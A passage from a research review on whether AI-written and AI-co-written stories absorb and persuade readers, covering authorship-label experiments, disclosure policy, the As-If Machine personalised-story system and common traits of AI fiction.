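That ending would make the message hard to miss, but it could also provoke objections, as the openly stated policies in Xu and colleagues' childcare story may have. Sears and Weisberg asked about quality and absorption, so their results don't show whether the AI stories would also have been better at changing opinions.

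The large number of readers makes the ratings of these six stories precise. But the study used only three AI stories and three human stories, so it is much weaker evidence of how the two compare in general. The result might have been different if the researchers had chosen livelier human stories.

### When the readers are experts

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary adults recruited online. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found that writers in training read differently. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and graduates of creative writing programmes write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers, who included students from leading American writing programmes and people recruited online, compared AI and human excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written which.

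The experts strongly preferred the human excerpts to those the models wrote from prompts. The odds ratio for choosing the AI's writing was 0.13 on quality and 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style, where 1 would mean no preference. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that many everyday readers preferred the AI's excerpts.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts, in this case an author's own books. Even the experts often preferred the resulting excerpts, for both style and quality. So their first verdict partly reflected how the researchers had used the models. A test using a single prompt could underestimate what someone with more time and a collection of suitable books could get from the same technology.

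These readers judged craft. Green and Brock expected craftsmanship to affect transportation, but a reader comparing the quality of two short excerpts is unlikely to become absorbed in either. The task also rewarded imitating a famous style, which a persuader would rarely need to do.

Evidence from other languages is more limited. Farrell gave 20 readers AI-written and human-written short fiction in Italian, and concluded that the results challenge the assumption that people prefer human authors. The sample is too small to do much more than raise that possibility, since even a 14 to 6 preference for one of two stories would be compatible with chance. Farrell also asked 69 professional translators to pick out the human story from among AI-generated ones. Nearly as many got the classification backwards as got it right. The translators apparently noticed differences between the texts, but many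 drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Why the results on absorption conflict

The table sets out how the main experiments differed.

| Study | How the AI text came about | Human text | What readers reported | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4, from descriptions and materials of existing stories | Three stories from research and interventions | Transportation, counterarguing, beliefs | Less transporting in one study of three, fewer objections in two, about as persuasive |
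| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5, from a one-line topic | 100 stories by students | Transportation, enjoyment, appreciation, novelty | Less transporting, otherwise equal |
| Sears and Weisberg | ChatGPT, versions of human stories | Three stories | Absorption, quality | More absorbing, higher quality |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Three models with prompts, then fine-tuning on authors' books | Excerpts by trained writers | Preference on style and quality | Experts preferred humans before fine-tuning and often AI afterwards |

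Better models probably contributed to the differences between the three experiments' results. GPT-3.5 did worse than students, GPT-4 roughly matched research materials, and ChatGPT came out ahead in the most recently published experiment. But the experiments also used different tasks, human stories and readers, and none of them gave an older and a newer model the same assignment.

The experiments also differed in where the plot came from. GPT-3.5 had to invent a story about a saleswoman, whereas in the other two experiments on absorption the model started from something a person had devised. A model that retells a human story keeps its characters and central conflict, so the comparison is mostly about how the story is told. This is a fair test of using AI to rewrite existing campaign material, but it is less informative about an AI that has to work out for itself how to dramatise a claim.

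Rachel Son and colleagues reversed this arrangement in a survey of 260 American adults in May 2023. The University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes how ChatGPT wrote a short story from a prompt asking for 1,000 words, and the researchers produced a human version by keeping the plot and adding metaphors, similes and vivid imagery. Readers understood both versions equally well and were equally focused and emotionally engaged, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. They enjoyed the story more when they believed that a person had written it. Adding literary language without changing the plot made no detectable difference to engagement, which suggests that differences in plot may explain part of the conflict, although the additions may not have been very good.

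The information a model is given can even reverse a result. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, readers felt less empathy for stories from a ready-made ChatGPT collection than for human ones (*d* = 0.24), but more for stories that ChatGPT had written in response to an experience of their own (*d* = 0.47). The second comparison gives the AI an advantage that has little to do with writing skill, because only its stories were tailored to the reader.

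The choice of human stories matters just as much. The German students were told to entertain, so a reader looking for diversion might get into their stories more easily than into a more accomplished story that demands patience. Genre may matter too. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. These genres have strong conventions that appear often in a language model's training data.

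These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not allow much confidence about how much each one matters. Reader expertise is the best supported, because Chakrabarty and colleagues compared experts and ordinary readers on the same task. They also compared prompting with fine-tuning. The evidence for the effects of plot and of the choice of human stories comes mainly from comparisons between experiments.

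### From absorption to persuasion

Even a reliable difference in absorption would probably mean only a small difference in persuasion. Suppose the usual correlation of .25 to .45 between transportation and attitudes came entirely from absorption changing people's minds. The gap of 0.21 standard deviations between the students and GPT-3.5 would then produce a difference in attitudes of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take thousands of readers, and the German experiment had 380.

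The same calculation applies when the AI story is more absorbing. Readers absorbed in it may be a little more open to its message, but the message itself and how plainly the story states it could easily matter more.

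## What happens when readers are told that AI wrote the story

Readers rate a story somewhat lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and are often less absorbed in it. It is much less certain that an AI label makes the story less persuasive. Most researchers who tested labels on stories asked what readers thought of the text, not whether it had changed their opinions.

### One text, two labels

Chu and Liu varied both the true author of a story and its authorship label. Most researchers who study labels give every group the same text and vary only the label, so any average difference beyond chance comes from what readers believe about the author. At least one label must then be false, and researchers usually reveal the true author at the end.

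Most experiments on stories have compared an AI label only with a human label, so they can't distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for a human author. Suppose readers rate Marta's story 4.7 with a human label, 4.5 without a label and 4.4 with an AI label. The AI label lowers the rating by 0.1 and the human label raises it by 0.2, but an experiment without the unlabelled story would show only the total difference of 0.3.

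### Absorption and the author's life experience

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports two experiments with human-written stories. In the first, 325 people in a German sample each read one of two stories, either about a couple's final goodbye or about a couple who oversleep on the day of their flight. Before the story, one group read that the author was born in 1956 and studied at Dartmouth College. The other group read that the author was an AI, with a short explanation of how such programs build new stories from the structures of existing ones.

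Transportation averaged 4.91 on the 7-point scale with the human label and 4.35 with the AI label (*d* = 0.45). This gap is about twice as large as the one Appel and colleagues later found between stories actually written by students and those written by ChatGPT.

In the second experiment, 489 Americans read the opening of either a story about everyday life or a science fiction story involving robots. The table shows their average transportation.

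| Genre | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary fiction | 5.35 | 4.54 | 0.81 |
| Science fiction | 4.97 | 4.67 | 0.30 |

The effect was significantly smaller for science fiction, where it was not quite significant on its own (*p* = .060). Messingschlager and Appel report effect sizes of *d* = 0.17 for science fiction and 0.45 for the other genre, but their means and standard deviations imply larger values, about 0.24 and 0.64. The reported figures appear to come from a formula that counts the whole sample in each comparison, although only half the participants read each genre.

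Their explanation is that readers care whether an author could have lived through something like the story. Publicity for John le Carré's spy novels, for example, mentions his work for British intelligence. Readers who know of such experience expect a realistic story, and expecting a good story makes it easier to become absorbed in it. Earlier research found that people credit AI with some ability to plan but hardly any ability to feel. An AI would therefore seem a poor author for a story about lovers saying goodbye or a mother frightened when she wakes to her son coughing, but a more plausible author for a story about robots.

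The researchers did not measure readers' expectations, and the genre result supports this account only weakly. Most of the narrowing came from readers who saw the human label, who were 0.38 points less transported into science fiction than into contemporary fiction. Readers who saw the AI label were only 0.13 points more transported into science fiction, a difference that could be due to chance. The science fiction stories may have been less absorbing, and the AI label may have compensated for that. Or readers may have doubted that someone born in 1956 was suited to writing about robots. A group that saw no label would have helped to separate these explanations.

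The description of the AI was also longer and more technical than that of the human author, which may have put some readers off. And the experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, when few people had read anything by a language model.

### Sixteen experiments on the penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, tested labels on a much larger scale, with 27,491 participants in 16 preregistered experiments. People read a poem or a piece of prose, nearly always by ChatGPT, and rated qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. Some believed an AI had written it, and others believed the writer was a poet or a participant in an earlier study. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A trade-press summary, *The authenticity penalty*, reports an average effect of *d* = 0.24, significant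 in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, the average reader who sees a human label gives a higher rating than about 59% of those who see an AI label.

The researchers spent most of the series trying to make this penalty disappear:

- They varied the text, comparing first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, and cheerful with sad or neutral pieces.
- They asked some people to judge the writing as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence.
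- They had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities beforehand.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two follow-ups with about 900 people each.
- They described the AI as a tool that a human writer had used.

None of these attempts reliably helped. The last one, crediting a person using AI, is the most relevant to real publishing, where people often write with some help from AI. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors. Ratings fell by 0.39 points whether the label credited an AI or a person using an AI.

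The series also casts doubt on the exception for science fiction. In an experiment with 2,739 people, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens. But in a follow-up with 3,510 people, alien characters did not reduce this effect, and robot characters reduced it slightly at most. These experiments measured ratings rather than transportation, so they don't directly contradict Messingschlager and Appel.

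Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity because the label had almost no effect on ratings once they controlled for how authentic the writing seemed. But authenticity may not be the cause, since readers gave both ratings after seeing the label, and someone who dislikes a text for any reason may also call it inauthentic.

The effort readers think went into a story may also help explain the label's effect. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), people read one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They typically guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when the label named a human author, and 6 minutes when it named an AI. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more (*r* = .29).

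Yet the labels made no significant difference to ratings in that experiment. Stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The difference between the two labels was about 0.14 standard deviations. The analysis included only 254 people, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the average in the 16 experiments, and the result does not show that the penalty has faded. Unlabelled stories scored lowest, which gives no support to the idea that adding an AI label to an unlabelled story lowers its rating.

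### Ratings and behaviour

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the penalty affects what readers do. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. They gave it to 654 Americans and told half of them that ChatGPT had written it. The others had reason to believe it was by Brown.

The story stopped just as the professor began replying to a student. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. A random draw set the real price, so it was in their interest to answer honestly.

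Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. The largest drops were for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere, which included whether readers felt present in the scene. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents out of about 18, and by 0.04 minutes of work. Reading time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. Even the 37% who said they would have paid more for a human story, or less for an AI one, offered about the same amount with either label.

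This is good evidence against a large effect on behaviour, but not against a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the ratings drove the offers, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would lower offers by about 1.3 cents, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations. Participants also made their offers halfway through the story, when many would have wanted to know how it ended regardless of who wrote it. A label might have more influence on whether people start reading.

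The AI label may have made people read less attentively. Readers in the AI group spent about as long on the page as the others, but the share who remembered which character had said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower. Reduced attention would matter if absorption is what makes stories persuasive.

### Labels on arguments

Researchers have measured persuasion itself for arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

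The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label ended up 1.04 points lower than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval: 2.89 lower to 0.80 higher). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). Most people noticed and believed the labels, including 95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group. When the researchers excluded those who did not believe them, the gap between the two labels grew to 1.82 points but was still not quite significant.

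An AI label may even help a message that people are inclined to reject. *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, reports four experiments with 2,061 people. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes how participants read an argument against their own position on a policy issue, such as a case against vaccination for supporters of vaccines. They were more receptive when they believed the argument came from an AI, which they saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In other experiments in the series, the AI label made people more willing to share such arguments and less hostile to the other side. However, people can be receptive to an argument without being persuaded by it, and the researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as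 preliminary.

Other results are less favourable to AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by Ballot and colleagues, studied conversations with a language model about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. According to a review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the conversations reduced the 554 participants' conspiracy beliefs, but the reduction was larger when people thought they were talking to a human. The review also describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly compensated. The effect of a label on arguments therefore seems to depend on the topic and on who people imagine the source would otherwise be.

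### Whether a label protects more against stories

An AI label may weaken stories more than arguments. Walsh reports that people who read political messages without knowing who wrote them credited the human ones with narrative and personal experience and the AI ones with logic and facts, so an AI label fits an argument better than a story. Gallegos and colleagues also expect the label to carry a larger penalty if models write more personal, human-sounding messages.

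However, a label could make a story seem less like an attempt to persuade, as it did for the opposing arguments. This might reduce reactance among readers who dislike the story's message. Chu and Liu's readers objected more when they saw an AI label, which counts against this, but nobody has tested it with people who strongly opposed a story's message.

The table shows why the existing experiments can't settle the question. Effects are for the AI label compared with a human one.

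| Experiment | Text | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messingschlager and Appel, first experiment | Stories | Transportation | 0.45 SD lower |
| Raj and colleagues | Stories and poems | Ratings | 0.24 SD lower |
| Abel and Johnson | Story | Ratings | 0.28 SD lower |
| Abel and Johnson | Story | Money and work offered | No detectable difference |
| Todasco and Cesare | Stories | Ratings | 0.14 SD lower, not significant |
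| Chu and Liu | Stories | Story-consistent beliefs | Lower |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Arguments | Policy support | 1.04 points lower, not significant |

Nearly all the evidence on stories is about how people experienced or judged the text, while the best evidence on arguments is about opinions. The labels also varied. "Expert AI model" sounds more authoritative than a paragraph about algorithms, and the human alternative ranged from an acclaimed author to an anonymous study participant. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

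An AI label could weaken stories more than arguments, less, or equally, because the ranges of possible effects on opinions overlap. If the usual correlation of .25 to .45 between transportation and attitudes were entirely causal, a drop of 0.45 in transportation would make readers' attitudes 0.11 to 0.20 standard deviations less consistent with the story. With the much weaker link that Oschatz and Marker estimated, the shift in attitudes would be about 0.02 standard deviations. For arguments, if policy support had a standard deviation of 25 points, the data are consistent with a penalty of up to 0.12 standard deviations. Settling the question would take an experiment that presents the same claim as a story and as a content-matched argument, with the same labels and the same opinion questions for both.

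### Why a lower rating need not mean a smaller change of mind

Ratings measure what readers think of a story, while attitude questions measure what they think about its subject. Someone who learns that an AI wrote Marta's story has an obvious reason to rate it as less authentic, but no comparable reason to think that smoke alarms matter less. They can consider the story second-rate and still remember the battery in the remote control when their own alarm chirps. Similarly, labeling a story as fiction has little effect on what readers come to believe.

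Experiments on arguments show that ratings can be misleading. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment where people rated arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far opinions moved, and found that the difference between the two labels was small and not significant. People may say a source would not persuade them but still change their minds about as much as everyone else.

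Even if better-liked stories are more persuasive, the loss would be small, as it is with absorption. If the correlation between liking and attitudes were .3 and entirely causal, the average penalty of 0.24 would lower attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations, about a quarter of the expected effect of a story compared with a placebo story.

Chu and Liu found that an AI label lowered story-consistent beliefs, which is more informative than finding that a label lowered ratings. Their result suggests that labels offer some protection against being persuaded by stories. But it comes from one set of three stories, so researchers would need to repeat the study with many more to estimate how much protection to expect.

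### Disclosure as a defence

Several governments and companies already require labels on AI-generated content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI generated content may not change its persuasiveness* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy such content to label it, while two American bills introduced in 2023 did not pass. *When AI admits its flaws* also cites requirements in South Korea and Meta's "AI info" labels.

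Under such rules, human-written texts would normally carry no label, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. For arguments, Gallegos and colleagues found practically no difference. For stories, the comparison by Todasco and Cesare is too imprecise to show whether adding a label lowers or raises ratings, and it provides no evidence about opinions. The larger penalties in other experiments may overstate the effect of a disclosure rule.

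Readers also have to notice a label for it to affect them. Todasco and Cesare put theirs directly above a 200-word story, and 14% of participants could not correctly identify the stated author afterwards. In the first experiment by Messingschlager and Appel, 71 of 423 people failed a similar check. Both teams left these people out of their main analyses, so those results describe readers who noticed the label. People scrolling through a feed would probably miss a label more often.

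Telling people afterwards is another option, but it may come too late, because corrections after a story usually leave part of its effect in place. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people learned only after reading whether AI had generated the stories. In the group most sceptical on learning that it had, some said the perspectives in the stories were still valid, while others trusted the stories less. These were self-reported reactions, not measurements of their opinions.

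The larger problem is that labels protect only the readers who see them. People who use AI stories to mislead have an incentive to leave the label off, and most readers can't identify AI writing without one. Honest writers also have an incentive to hide their use of AI, since readers penalise AI-assisted human authors as much as they penalise an AI working alone.

Labelling only some AI-written stories could backfire. When a message had no label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people assumed that a human had written it, 31% assumed an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If labels became common, more readers might assume that unlabelled stories were written by humans. An unlabelled AI story would then gain whatever advantage a human label gives. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is a reason to judge a disclosure rule by its effect on the AI stories left unlabelled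 as well as the labelled ones.

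## Stories that AI builds from people's own lives

A language model can write a different story for each reader, and can let readers help write their own. In two experiments, people who wrote a story about their own life with an AI's help felt closer to the risk it described than people who read an expert's story. Their opinions changed substantially on satellite security but little on science funding. It is unclear how much of this came from personalisation rather than from the facts in the stories or the act of writing.

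### Matching a story to its reader

Before language models, tailoring a story meant writing a few versions in advance. *A multilevel intervention to promote HPV vaccination among young adults in Texas* describes a trial in which men get stories with male narrators and women get stories with female ones. Some of the written stories also have separate versions for people who are sexually active and people who are not.

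Evidence is mixed on whether such matching helps. In *The effectiveness of adaptation of the protagonist in narrative impact* (2014), 220 people read a story about someone with a disease. Those who read about a main character similar to themselves thought they were at greater risk of the disease, apparently because they related the story to themselves. But when De Graaf, Sanders and Hoeken (2016) reviewed the research on health stories in *Characteristics of narrative interventions and health effects*, they did not find similar characters a promising way to produce effects.

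Sharing a character's circumstances, such as having an alarm that chirps, may matter more to a reader than sharing her age or sex. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to match stories to the circumstances of 31 people aged 61 to 82. Each participant read four first-person stories about an older person making progress with a health habit. Two were about eating and the same for everyone. The model based the other two on what the participant wanted to change, what stood in the way and why it mattered to them.

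Participants rated the personalised stories 0.58 points more relevant and 0.40 points more relatable on a 7-point scale, but did not reliably feel more empathy for the narrator. A story about walking is more relevant than one about eating to someone who is trying to walk more, so the higher ratings may reflect the topic rather than finer personal details. The researchers did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's intentions or behaviour.

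Personalisation can also draw attention to the AI. *Perfectly to a Tee* (2024) found that some readers thought AI-personalised stories matched their situation so closely that they seemed less authentic. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* found that stories ChatGPT wrote in response to readers' own experiences lost their advantage over human-written ones when readers were told who wrote them, which lowered their empathy for the ChatGPT stories by 0.40 standard deviations.

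### How the As-If Machine works

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, made each participant both the main character and the co-author of a story. Their system has four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, and works in five steps:

1. The participant answers questions about their life, which the system turns into a profile.
2. The Initializer writes an opening in which some event disrupts that person's day.
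3. The Predictor forecasts what the event would mean for them.
4. The Storyteller combines the opening and the consequences into a short plot, which the participant does not see.
5. The participant continues the story from the opening. When they pause, the Autocompleter suggests the next few words, based on the profile, the plot and the text so far. They can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it.

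In a version about smoke alarms, the AI might ask who lives with you and when you last changed the battery. It could then open the story with the alarm chirping in your hallway on a night when you are tired, and leave you to write what you did about it.

During early testing, people objected when the Autocompleter completed "I was" with an emotion they did not feel, so the researchers instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the participant. In the experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions, or about one in six. The text they accepted mostly added places, objects and events, while their own text had more emotion and many more first-person pronouns. ChatGPT's stories in the German experiment by Appel and colleagues had very few of these pronouns, so co-writing may supply first-person language that AI stories lack.

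### Science funding and satellites

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system in two preregistered experiments with American adults. In April 2026, 1,007 people took part in one on science funding. About a third of them spent six minutes co-writing a story in which they needed a specialist for the health problem that concerned them most. The earliest appointment was 14 months away because the hospital had lost a federal grant for training specialists.

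In August 2026, 894 people took part in an experiment on satellite cybersecurity. The co-writers had seven minutes to describe what their life would be like after a cyberattack disabled a satellite network. The form had asked which service they relied on most, how much cash they would have and whom they would most want to reach.

Each experiment had two control groups. One read a short vignette written by experts on the same issue. For science funding, this was a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy. For satellites, it was a scenario from a NATO workshop about everyday life after an attack. The other group used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

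Afterwards, participants rated how psychologically close they felt to the issue (for example, whether they could clearly imagine how it might affect them) and answered questions about policy. The table shows how the co-writers differed from each control group, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Compared with the vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
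|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Attitudes, science funding | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Attitudes, satellites | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The effects on closeness were nearly identical in the two experiments. By contrast, in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) had mixed results when they tried to make climate change feel closer.

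The effects on attitudes differed widely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the satellite co-writers rated the priority of cybersecurity grants at 74 on average, while both control groups averaged 62. For science funding, the advantage over the vignette was barely significant, and the advantage over unrelated writing was not.

Neither vignette clearly changed attitudes, so outperforming them is a modest result. People who read the cancer story were 0.06 standard deviations less favourable to science funding than people who had written about celebrities or colours. Readers of the NATO scenario were 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to satellite security than the equivalent group. Either difference could be due to chance.

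Unrelated writing is the better benchmark because it resembles a placebo story. Human-made stories typically have a larger effect than a placebo or no message, by 0.25 to 0.3 on the same day. The co-written satellite stories had more than twice that advantage, and the science stories had less than half of it.

### Familiarity and settled opinions

Co-writing had larger effects on people who said they knew little about the issue. Among those who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, it improved attitudes by 0.32 compared with the vignette and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among everyone else, both effects were about zero. For satellites, the corresponding effects were 0.68 and 0.84 among less familiar people, and 0.47 and 0.53 among the rest.

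The evidence is stronger for closeness than for attitudes. When the researchers used the full familiarity scale instead of splitting people into two groups, familiarity reliably predicted only the effect on closeness, and only when the stories were compared with unrelated writing.

Familiarity also can't explain why the satellite stories changed attitudes more. Participants were about equally unfamiliar with both issues, averaging just under 3 out of 7. And people who knew more about satellite security still changed more than people who knew little about science funding.

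Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that opinions were more settled on science funding than on satellite cybersecurity. They found that about 30 times as many news stories mentioned science funding over two years. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in the control groups' attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellite cybersecurity. When asked what had worked and what hadn't, 13.7% of people in the science experiment mentioned an existing view or prior knowledge, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment.

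The questions are another possible explanation. In the science experiment, one attitude question was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about waiting for a doctor gives readers little reason to change their answer. The other was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. Answers averaged 17% to 19% with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a modest change would be hard to detect. For the satellite experiment, the researchers replaced these with seven questions that were more direct, including whether people would oppose a politician who proposed cuts.

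### Closeness and transportation

Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the system around Green's advice on transporting stories, but transportation explained little of the system's advantage. They pooled the two experiments for a mediation analysis comparing co-writers with vignette readers. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.37 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of closeness was associated with a 0.42 rise in attitudes, holding transportation constant. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect through closeness of about 0.15.

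The path through closeness and then transportation to attitudes added 0.05. The path through transportation alone was 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.03. Together, the three paths accounted for 59% of the effect on attitudes.

This suggests that a story can persuade people by making them realise that its events could happen to them, as well as by absorbing them. The entertainment overcoming resistance model includes a similar idea, that identifying with a character weakens the belief that misfortune happens only to other people, and in a co-written story the participant is the character.

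The analysis does not prove that closeness changed attitudes, because the researchers measured everything after the story and did not vary closeness separately. They also assumed that closeness increases transportation. If transportation instead made the issue feel close, they would have attributed some of its effect to closeness. Adjusting for transportation left most of the effect on closeness, while adjusting for closeness removed the effect on transportation. This pattern fits their assumed order better than the reverse, but it doesn't establish which came first.

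The closeness and attitude questions also overlapped. In the satellite experiment, one closeness question was whether satellite cybersecurity felt relevant to the participant's life, and one attitude question was how important it was to them personally. This overlap may explain some of the link between closeness and attitudes.

The result also does not show that transportation is unimportant in persuasion. Both groups had a story, and in the science experiment the co-writers were not significantly more transported than the vignette readers. Because the two groups were about equally absorbed, transportation could hardly explain a difference between them.

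Personal relevance can also distract people from the policy. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding. Precise details can make a story more vivid, but they also give people something to dispute. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem, while others found it unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the complaints were that the scenario was implausible.

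### What the control groups leave open

The vignettes differed from the co-written stories in more than personalisation. The cancer story was about what research can achieve, while the co-written stories were about what happens when funding disappears. The NATO scenario was a closer match, but participants still read it instead of helping to write it. Some participants would have to co-write the same story about a stranger to isolate the effect of personalisation, and others would have to read a finished story about themselves to isolate the effect of writing.

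No group received an argument with the same claims as the stories, and this matters most for the stories about satellites. The instructions for these stories included the fact that banks and power grids depend on timing signals from satellites. About a third of the substantive comments on what had worked were about discovering such dependencies, or how much the participant relied on satellites. An argument could convey this in a sentence or two. It might also have worked as well as the stories, since in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots told to supply facts were more persuasive than those told to tell stories.

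Participants knew that a writing assistant was helping them, and even those with unfavourable views of AI felt closer to both issues than either control group did. Participants who accepted more of the AI's text felt no closer to the issues, and had no more supportive attitudes, than those who accepted less. The system's influence therefore seems to come mainly from the scenario it sets up, not from the words it suggests.

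This could be misused, because whoever runs the system chooses the threat and its supposed cause, and could make an invented risk feel personal. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that writing a story is less risky than being shown AI content. But participants who felt more in control of the story were no less supportive of the policy (*r* = .04), so feeling in control may offer little protection.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that some people already use chatbots to write fiction for themselves, although heavy users account for most of this use. Some of them repeatedly request variations of the same story. But these users chose their own subjects, and it is unknown how many people would spend seven minutes on a campaign's scenario without being paid.

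### Stories made from a community's comments

AI can also build stories from the lives of a reader's neighbours. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* describes a project in an American district that was considering new school boundaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined residents' comments, usually three to five at a time, into stories with a single first-person narrator. Human reviewers dropped 66 of the 190 drafts and edited 44.

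In an experiment, 198 American parents from outside the project each read four texts, two supporting boundary changes and two opposing them. One group read AI stories that focused on experiences, another read AI stories full of opinions, and a third read a mixture. A control group read lightly edited excerpts from the residents' own comments.

On a 5-point scale, respect for the perspective in the story averaged 3.72 for experience-heavy stories and 3.77 for mixed ones, compared with 3.29 for opinion-heavy ones. Trust averaged 3.64 for experience-heavy stories and 3.26 for opinion-heavy ones. In a further analysis, experience-heavy stories scored about a third of a point higher than the residents' own words on both measures.

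The groups did not differ significantly in how much their views on school diversity changed. This is weak evidence that the stories failed to persuade, because everyone read both sides and any effects could have cancelled out.

Before learning who had written the texts, 48% of people who read mixed stories suspected an AI, compared with 39% in the experience group, 33% in the opinion group, and 28% of those who read real residents' comments. Each group had only about 50 people, so even the largest of these gaps is barely distinguishable from chance.

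When the researchers revealed that AI had generated the stories, many readers said it made no difference. The strongest objections came from the experience and mixed groups, including one from a reader who felt "scammed". Readers may trust a narrator more when a story includes concrete experiences, but they also have more reason to feel deceived when they learn that the narrator doesn't exist.

People in the district were more accepting. Only 5 of the 21 interviewees criticised the use of AI, and others said it made sense given the number of comments and the human review. Speaking directly to a researcher may have made them more polite than anonymous participants online.

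Twelve of the 21 participants responded to their first story by immediately talking about their own family or experiences, much as Strange and Leung's account of remindings would predict. But participants who recognised the events did not always accept the conclusion. One member of school staff agreed that the problems in the stories were real, but said that new boundaries would not fix them.

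## What AI stories look like, and whether a machine can score them

AI-written stories tend to explain their themes, follow a single plot and play down conflict. Some of these traits should make a story more absorbing and others less, but researchers have tested hardly any of them on readers. Software can measure the traits, and it can usually distinguish a suspenseful passage from a dull one when the difference is large. Nobody has shown that it can predict how much a story will change people's opinions.

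### The same plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, analysed 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with only the nationality changed. They counted words across all the stories and closely read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli ones.

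Most of the stories had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town that is losing touch with its traditions or facing an outside threat, and solves the problem by organising a festival or another community event. Romance was almost absent. If Marta's story followed this plot, she would move back to her home village and hold a fire-safety fair.

The stories differed by nationality mostly in their scenery. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train". Twenty of the Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines", and they typically feature a young woman who meets a spirit in the forest. She is often called Freya, a rare name in Norway today. The Palestinian stories nearly always include an olive tree. Some mention soldiers, but the villagers respond with murals, vigils and festivals. In the Israeli stories, the war is further in the background, and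 the villain may be a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove.

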